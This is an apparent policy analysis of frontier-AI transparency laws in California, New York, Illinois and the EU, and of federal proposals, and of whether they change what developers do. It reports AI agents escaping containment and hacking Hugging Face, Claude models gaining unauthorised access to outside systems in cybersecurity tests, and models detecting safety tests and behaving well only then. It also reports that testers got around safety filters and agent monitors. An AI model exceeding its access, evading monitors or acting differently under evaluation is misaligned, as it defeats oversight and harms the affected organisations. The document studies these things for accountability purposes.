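SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

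The law is mainly about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Discrimination, job losses and bad medical advice fall outside the definition, however many people they affect.

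### The safety framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company

- decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous, and tests for them
- reduces the risks it finds, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
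- protects unreleased models from theft
- responds to safety incidents
- handles the risks of its own internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must also explain how it draws on national and international standards, who inside the company makes sure the process is followed, and when it will update the document.

The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and prescribes no tests. One company could call a model dangerous if it helps a novice make a pathogen, while another could call it dangerous if it helps a trained biologist do so. The same model might pass under one company's framework and fail under the other's, and both companies would comply with the law.

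The state laws that made factories plan to use fewer toxic chemicals likewise let each firm decide what to put in its plan. SB 53 goes further in one respect, because the developer must follow its framework and the state can fine it if it doesn't. But this gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that promises four weeks of testing breaks the law if it stops after three, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

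The second public document is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. A smaller developer's report contains little about safety. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include all of this in the system card or model card that many already publish.

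A developer must publish the report only when it releases a model to outsiders. It may use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to write code or do research, without publishing anything about it. But it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Those summaries are confidential. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's late changes.

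Developers can also redact parts of the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

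### Which incidents the state hears about

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
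2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth item covers near misses. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. It probably would not have to report a model that broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage either, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but California will receive few reports of them from AI developers.

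The short report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use assessments or whistleblowers' reports. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report that combines details of the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out names.

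### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish or silence them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it.

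Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding any director or officer the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

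These rules produce almost nothing for the public to read, but they may be the law's best check on the documents that developers publish. Members of the testing team can often tell whether the company followed its safety framework, which outsiders cannot determine by reading it.

The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. The section on fines covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no fine for ignoring them.

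### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments, which brought the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the laws' similarity more important than their "minor but meaningful" differences.

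The clearest difference is that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The contents of the report are the same, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. New York also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to KPMG's (2026) comparison of the three state laws.

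The more important difference may be who administers the law. New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk reports that this office will administer the act and enforce parts of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write further rules as broad. New York could therefore ask for more detail later without passing another law, whereas California gave its Office of Emergency Services very little power of this kind.

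Illinois's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the audits that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls it the first state law to require an independent third party to check large developers' compliance every year. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement and then removed it, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

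The company hires the auditor, who checks whether it followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Outsiders could still learn from the audit whether the company had kept its promises, which they can't learn from the framework alone. The law firm Thompson Coburn expects audit summaries to be among the documents that become public.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that whistleblower duties and a disclosure to the state begin in January 2027, and that frameworks and audits follow a year later. It also argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That seems right at least for the public documents, since people in every state can read a framework posted on a website.

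Another law firm, Akerman, compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to publish facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge. The comparison is useful, but investors get audited accounts in a standard format, and no standard format exists yet for reporting catastrophic risk.

### Europe's rules send more to the regulator

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

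Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties require action as well as disclosure, so the EU's rules are closer to command-and-control regulation than SB 53 is. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office and give information to companies that build products on the model.

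A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, much as developers do in California, but they send them to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Europeans therefore can't count on being able to read a developer's framework, as Californians can, and depend more on their regulator to read it.

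The code's deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for some other serious harms. The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in that it includes serious harm to property or the environment. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty depends on one definition, whose uncertain scope may lead companies to report too little.

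The largest possible fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Training data

California and the EU both require developers to publish information about their training data. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems of any size released since 2022, so it applies to many companies besides frontier developers. Developers must post documentation that includes the data's sources, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and roughly how many data points there are. The EU requires developers to publish a summary on a standard form, listing the main websites they copied and the approximate amount of each type of data. They report each amount as a range, and the top range for text is anything above 10 trillion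 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

These summaries are mainly useful to authors, publishers and people worried about privacy. A reader can learn little from them about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and supervision by independent board members.

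The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

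The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments requires publishing their findings. The only item on the list that companies have to announce is their timetable for safety controls. The accord could still lead companies to find and fix problems, but the public would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of whether they had.

A separate arrangement is more secretive. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government spend up to a month before release examining the national security risks of the most advanced models, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The administration kept the details of the process confidential, and the public can't read the rules for the tests or the results. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish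 the details.

### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress could replace all three state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal system is at least as strict.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI because it fears they will slow development. The White House's proposal for legislation would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

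The bills in Congress differ in what they offer in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

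In July Obernolte introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The act would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules. Based on that summary, the bill would keep most kinds of disclosure that states require and extend Illinois-style audits nationwide.

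A Senate draft bill goes beyond disclosure. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government stop unsafe releases, and override state AI laws.

None of these proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

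### What kind of information do these laws produce?

The AI laws mostly require companies to disclose plans, their own accounts of their tests, and incident reports, whereas the older disclosure laws mostly produced numbers or grades, such as pounds of a chemical or an A for hygiene.

| Duty | Kind of information | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (three states) | Plan | Public |
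| Transparency report (SB 53) | Company's account of its own tests | Public |
| Internal-use risk summaries (SB 53) | Company's account of its own tests | State only |
| Incident reports (three states) | Incident | State; in California, the public gets a yearly anonymised summary |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Closest to an inspector's grade | Summary probably public |
| Framework and model report (EU code) | Plan and company's account of its own tests | AI Office; public summaries in some cases |
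| Incident reports (EU) | Incident | Regulators |
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013 and EU) | Description with rough quantities | Public |
| External audit (White House Accord) | Closest to an inspector's grade | No promise to publish |
| Pre-release vetting (executive order) | Government's own assessment | Federal government only |

The only measurements that these laws clearly require developers to publish are the sizes of training datasets, which don't measure harm. A transparency report may contain many other numbers, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refused. But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests, so readers can't compare two companies' results directly, as they could with two biscuit labels. The legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law did little to standardise the reporting it made mandatory.

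Part of the reason is the kind of harm involved. A factory releases solvent every day, and someone can estimate how many pounds. The catastrophes SB 53 covers are rare and might never happen, so there is no quantity to measure, and a developer can only report how it looked for the danger and what it found.

Incidents are the exception because they have already happened, but the public will learn the least about them. California's yearly summary will combine incidents from all developers without naming any of them, much like a toxics inventory that published only a national total. A reader could learn that the number of incidents had doubled, but not which company was responsible.

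## Have disclosure rules changed what AI developers do?

A frontier developer can respond to a disclosure law by publishing more, by making what it publishes more accurate, or by making its models safer. It can do any one of these without the others. For example, a company could post 200 pages about a new model, leave out the most worrying test result, and release the model as planned. Making models safer is the equivalent of taking trans fat out of a biscuit, and so far there is less evidence of it than of the other two responses.

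### What developers published before the laws

The effect of the new AI laws is hard to measure because large developers were already publishing much of what the laws require. Researchers who study the toxics inventory have a different problem, since they lack official figures from before that law.

In October 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. It published the result, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an outside review by METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. Bowman and colleagues called it practice for duties that might arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside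 the companies. METR published the results as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require outside reviews of this kind.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Some of the documents that companies published under the law in 2026 would therefore have appeared anyway, so comparing 2026 with earlier years could overstate the law's effect. The comparison could also understate it, because companies knew in the autumn of 2025 that the law was coming and some may have started early, as manufacturers did before the first toxics figures were published.

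Other pressures changed at about the same time. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Competition between developers increased, and business customers had their own questions about the models they were buying. By October 2026, Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public, which brings its own disclosure duties.

There is no good comparison group either. Restaurant grades could be studied by comparing counties that had them with counties that didn't, but a framework published for Californians can be read just as easily in Texas. Developers too small for SB 53's heavier duties differ from the large ones in money, staff and the power of their models, so comparing the two groups can't show what the large ones would have done without the law.

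### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began in 2023, is the longest record of what developers publish. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, or how it tested for risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

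| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Much of the 21-point rise in 2024 came from the change in method. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports, the average company released new information on about 16 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). If each of those indicators earned a point, they would account for most of the rise. No law required these disclosures, so a standard set of questions and a public score can evidently get companies to publish more.

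The effect did not last. In 2025, only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The 2025 average is also lower partly because the researchers changed many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and none of them got more than 32 points. Without these four, the average would have been about 49.

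But some companies did become less open. Of the nine that the researchers scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The third edition came out a few weeks before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so it can't show what they changed. It does offer early evidence on the EU's code of practice. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. But they may already have been more open, which would also have made signing easier.

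Who a company sells to also seems to matter. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above the rest and took the top three places. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

These scores don't measure safety. A company can earn points for disclosing its energy use or its instructions to data workers, which have little to do with whether its model could help someone make a weapon. A company that tests its models thoroughly but keeps its training data secret will score worse than a careless one that publishes everything. The score also depends a lot on how much effort a company puts into its submission. Anthropic prepared a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 5 points. That drop doesn't necessarily reflect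 a change in how it builds or tests its models.

Disclosure is mixed on the indicators closest to safety. Most companies publish some tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

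### Training-data summaries in California

Compliance with AB 2013 is easier to check because the law requires developers to post a specific document from a specific date. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what the largest developers posted when the law took effect.

OpenAI posted a short document that describes its sources in general terms, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google's statement was about as brief and covered all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledged that some datasets may contain copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three statements is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to give outsiders a basis for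 demanding changes.

xAI sued in a federal court to block the law. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. It also objected that the law never explains how the information would help consumers, so that the real beneficiaries would be its competitors. Shen and colleagues want more disclosure, not less, but they make a similar complaint about the gap between what the law was meant to achieve and what it requires.

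A company can comply with AB 2013 and tell its readers very little. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the training data. After industry groups objected, legislators reduced this to "a high-level summary" and let companies report the number of data points as a range. Such general statements are almost impossible to check from outside, because people can't tell how much data went into a model just by using it. The law also has no enforcement provisions of its own.

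### SB 53's first year

The public sees SB 53's effects mostly through the frameworks and model reports that developers post. But developers published some of the most detailed safety documents of 2026 under voluntary policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, is 186 pages long.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It is mainly a guide for the officials who must implement the law, and it treats some basic questions as open, including how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort the incident reports it receives. The authors say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have a stake in the subject.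 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped write the 2025 report that proposed California's approach and has since joined Anthropic.

Their concern about incidents is well founded. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

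The case exposes a gap in the law but is not evidence that OpenAI broke it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has, because incident reports are confidential and the attorney general can investigate a company without announcing it. If no violations are made public, that could mean that developers are complying or that officials have not yet checked.

### How accurate are the published accounts?

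METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence on accuracy, because METR has read material that the public can't. The reviews cover only Anthropic, which volunteered, so they don't show whether its rivals are more or less candid.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on the danger that its models could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and found the evidence in the report inadequate. The argument relied partly on a small survey about how staff used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and also reviewed the planned changes. That second document, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*,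 still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's account of whether models might pursue goals their developers never intended. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

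METR had much more access for its November assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

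METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

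The public wording was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Trans-fat labels had a similar fault when they showed 0.4 grams as zero. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might not cover this kind of omission, because a company can defend each word as accurate.

The difference affected how readers would judge the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

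Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern given what the evidence was about. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

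They still have to trust METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they should not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports in public, which a reviewer trying to please the company would be unlikely to do, so its criticisms are more convincing than its reassurances.

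Anthropic's own report also contained bad news that a company wanting only to look good would have left out. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights, among other topics, an occasion when unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

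### Changes in testing and safeguards

It is hard to find a documented case in which a legal duty to publish changed how a developer tested, protected or released a model. The clearest example of outside scrutiny changing a developer's conduct comes from a voluntary review.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

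Here the benefit came before METR had published anything. Preparing records for an outsider made Anthropic look at them again. Some manufacturers may have learned in a similar way when they added up their toxic releases for the first time. The account is Anthropic's own, but a company has little reason to claim falsely that it overlooked an incident.

Criticism has also led Anthropic to correct what it says. In early 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version within three weeks, and expected the public version to change accordingly. Anthropic also walked back a statement in a letter to Congress that the cybersecurity incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals, according to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Better documents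 may help outsiders judge a model, but they don't make it safer by themselves.

Developers have strengthened some safeguards, for reasons other than disclosure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin that Anthropic's models have strong protections against biological misuse because the company saw worrying results in its own trials and blocked possible attempts at misuse. In September 2026 he also promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. SB 53 does not require this access, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

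SB 53 may have had effects that the public can't see. For example, an employee who has to write one of the confidential risk summaries for the state may notice a problem and get it fixed. Evidence of such effects would have to come from the companies, the state or a whistleblower.

### Weaker promises

SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less, since the state can now enforce their frameworks. Two of Calvin's criticisms suggest that Anthropic may have done so. He says the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control. He also says the separate "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company.

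According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that both changes were necessary for flexibility. The argument has some merit. A company that promised in 2023 to run a particular test might find by 2026 that its models pass or fail it for uninteresting reasons, and a law that punished the company for switching to a better test would do harm. But a promise to stop under stated conditions is valuable because it limits flexibility when stopping is expensive.

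Keeping two documents also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its legal commitments in the other document. Readers of the policy may assume that the state can enforce all of it.

The law may not have caused either change. A developer that expects its rivals to keep going has a commercial reason to drop a promise to stop, whether or not it could be fined for breaking that promise. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 risk reports. These changes make the reports harder to compare, though the new thresholds may not be weaker.

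A better test would compare each developer's last framework before SB 53 with its current one, promise by promise. If companies mainly softened the promises that the state can now enforce and kept the others, the law is the likelier explanation. If they softened both kinds of promises to a similar degree, competition is the likelier explanation.

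## Do the conditions behind the earlier successes hold for frontier AI, and could a law supply them?

The older disclosure laws worked best when firms caused a measurable harm, published comparable figures, could afford a fix, answered to people with power over them, and expected someone to check what they published. Frontier AI developers meet these conditions only in part. Legislators could supply some of the missing conditions, and California's have started to try.

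On 7 December 2026, state legislators introduced two bills that go well beyond SB 53. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. SB 27 would make developers publish each month how they divide their computing power, and would let the state limit how much they spend on building more capable models. The main part of the session begins in January 2027, so the details may change.

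### Measuring a harm that has not happened

Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so an AI developer tests how its models behave and infers the risk from the results. Those results are weaker evidence if a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell too, and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

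A model can consider that possibility and still behave as it normally would, so the 96 percent doesn't show how wrong the test results are. But simple arithmetic gives a bad case. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a share b of real tasks, recognises a share q of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Then:

measured rate = (1 − q) × b

If b is 5 percent and q is 96 percent, the measured rate is 0.2 percent. The developer would see 2 dangerous results in 1,000 tests, while 1,000 real tasks would produce 50. It could publish the 0.2 percent figure in good faith, and an auditor who repeated the tests would get the same answer.

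Hygiene inspectors in Los Angeles reduced a similar problem by arriving at random times. The closest equivalent for AI is to watch models doing real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs other AI agents that look for misbehaviour. A law could require developers to publish what such monitoring finds, for example how often agents got around a restriction per million tasks. That would be expensive, and the AI Security Institute warns that models are becoming harder to monitor. As a cheaper addition, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers publish how well each model detects tests, which would help readers decide how far to trust the other results.

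SB 27 would produce figures closer to the toxics inventory's pounds of chemicals. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the monthly reports would show how much computing power goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers. Readers could follow those figures over time and compare companies, but the figures would measure effort rather than danger, and they would depend on how each company labels its work. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that techniques for aligning a model are both a safeguard and a capability, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. A company could therefore report a larger share of computing power for safety by relabelling alignment work, much as some factories reduced their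 reported waste by moving it to another category.

Incidents are easier to count. Kolt and colleagues would include near misses, most of which SB 53 leaves out. As with hospital errors, though, a raw count could make the company that searches hardest look worse. It would partly correct for this if each company also published how much of its models' work it had searched.

### Tests that readers can compare

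SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so readers can't directly compare two companies' results. Test awareness makes comparison even harder. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If one recognises half of its tests and the other 96 percent, their measured rates will be 2.5 and 0.2 percent, and the second will look more than twelve times safer even though they are equally dangerous.

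In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. The agency also wants independent testing at every stage, from training to release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Common tests would make comparison easier, but they become outdated quickly. Charnock and colleagues would have every developer report results on a few public benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which does the same for software engineering. They acknowledge that the best models may already be approaching the top scores, after which the benchmarks will provide little information. The FDA never had to replace the unit on its trans fat label, because trans fat is the same substance it was in 2003.

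A fixed test also gives developers a target. Food companies in Chile cut sugar to just below the limit for a warning, and a developer could train a model to pass the official test without making it safer in other ways.

Legislators could avoid part of this problem by standardising how developers report a test instead of choosing the test. They could require each report to include how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how long experts spent trying to bypass them. Readers still couldn't rank all the models, but they could tell a serious test from a quick one. This would add little work for developers, because anyone who runs a test properly already records these details.

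### Cheap safeguards and expensive delays

Developers can fix many problems cheaply once an outsider has found them. Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

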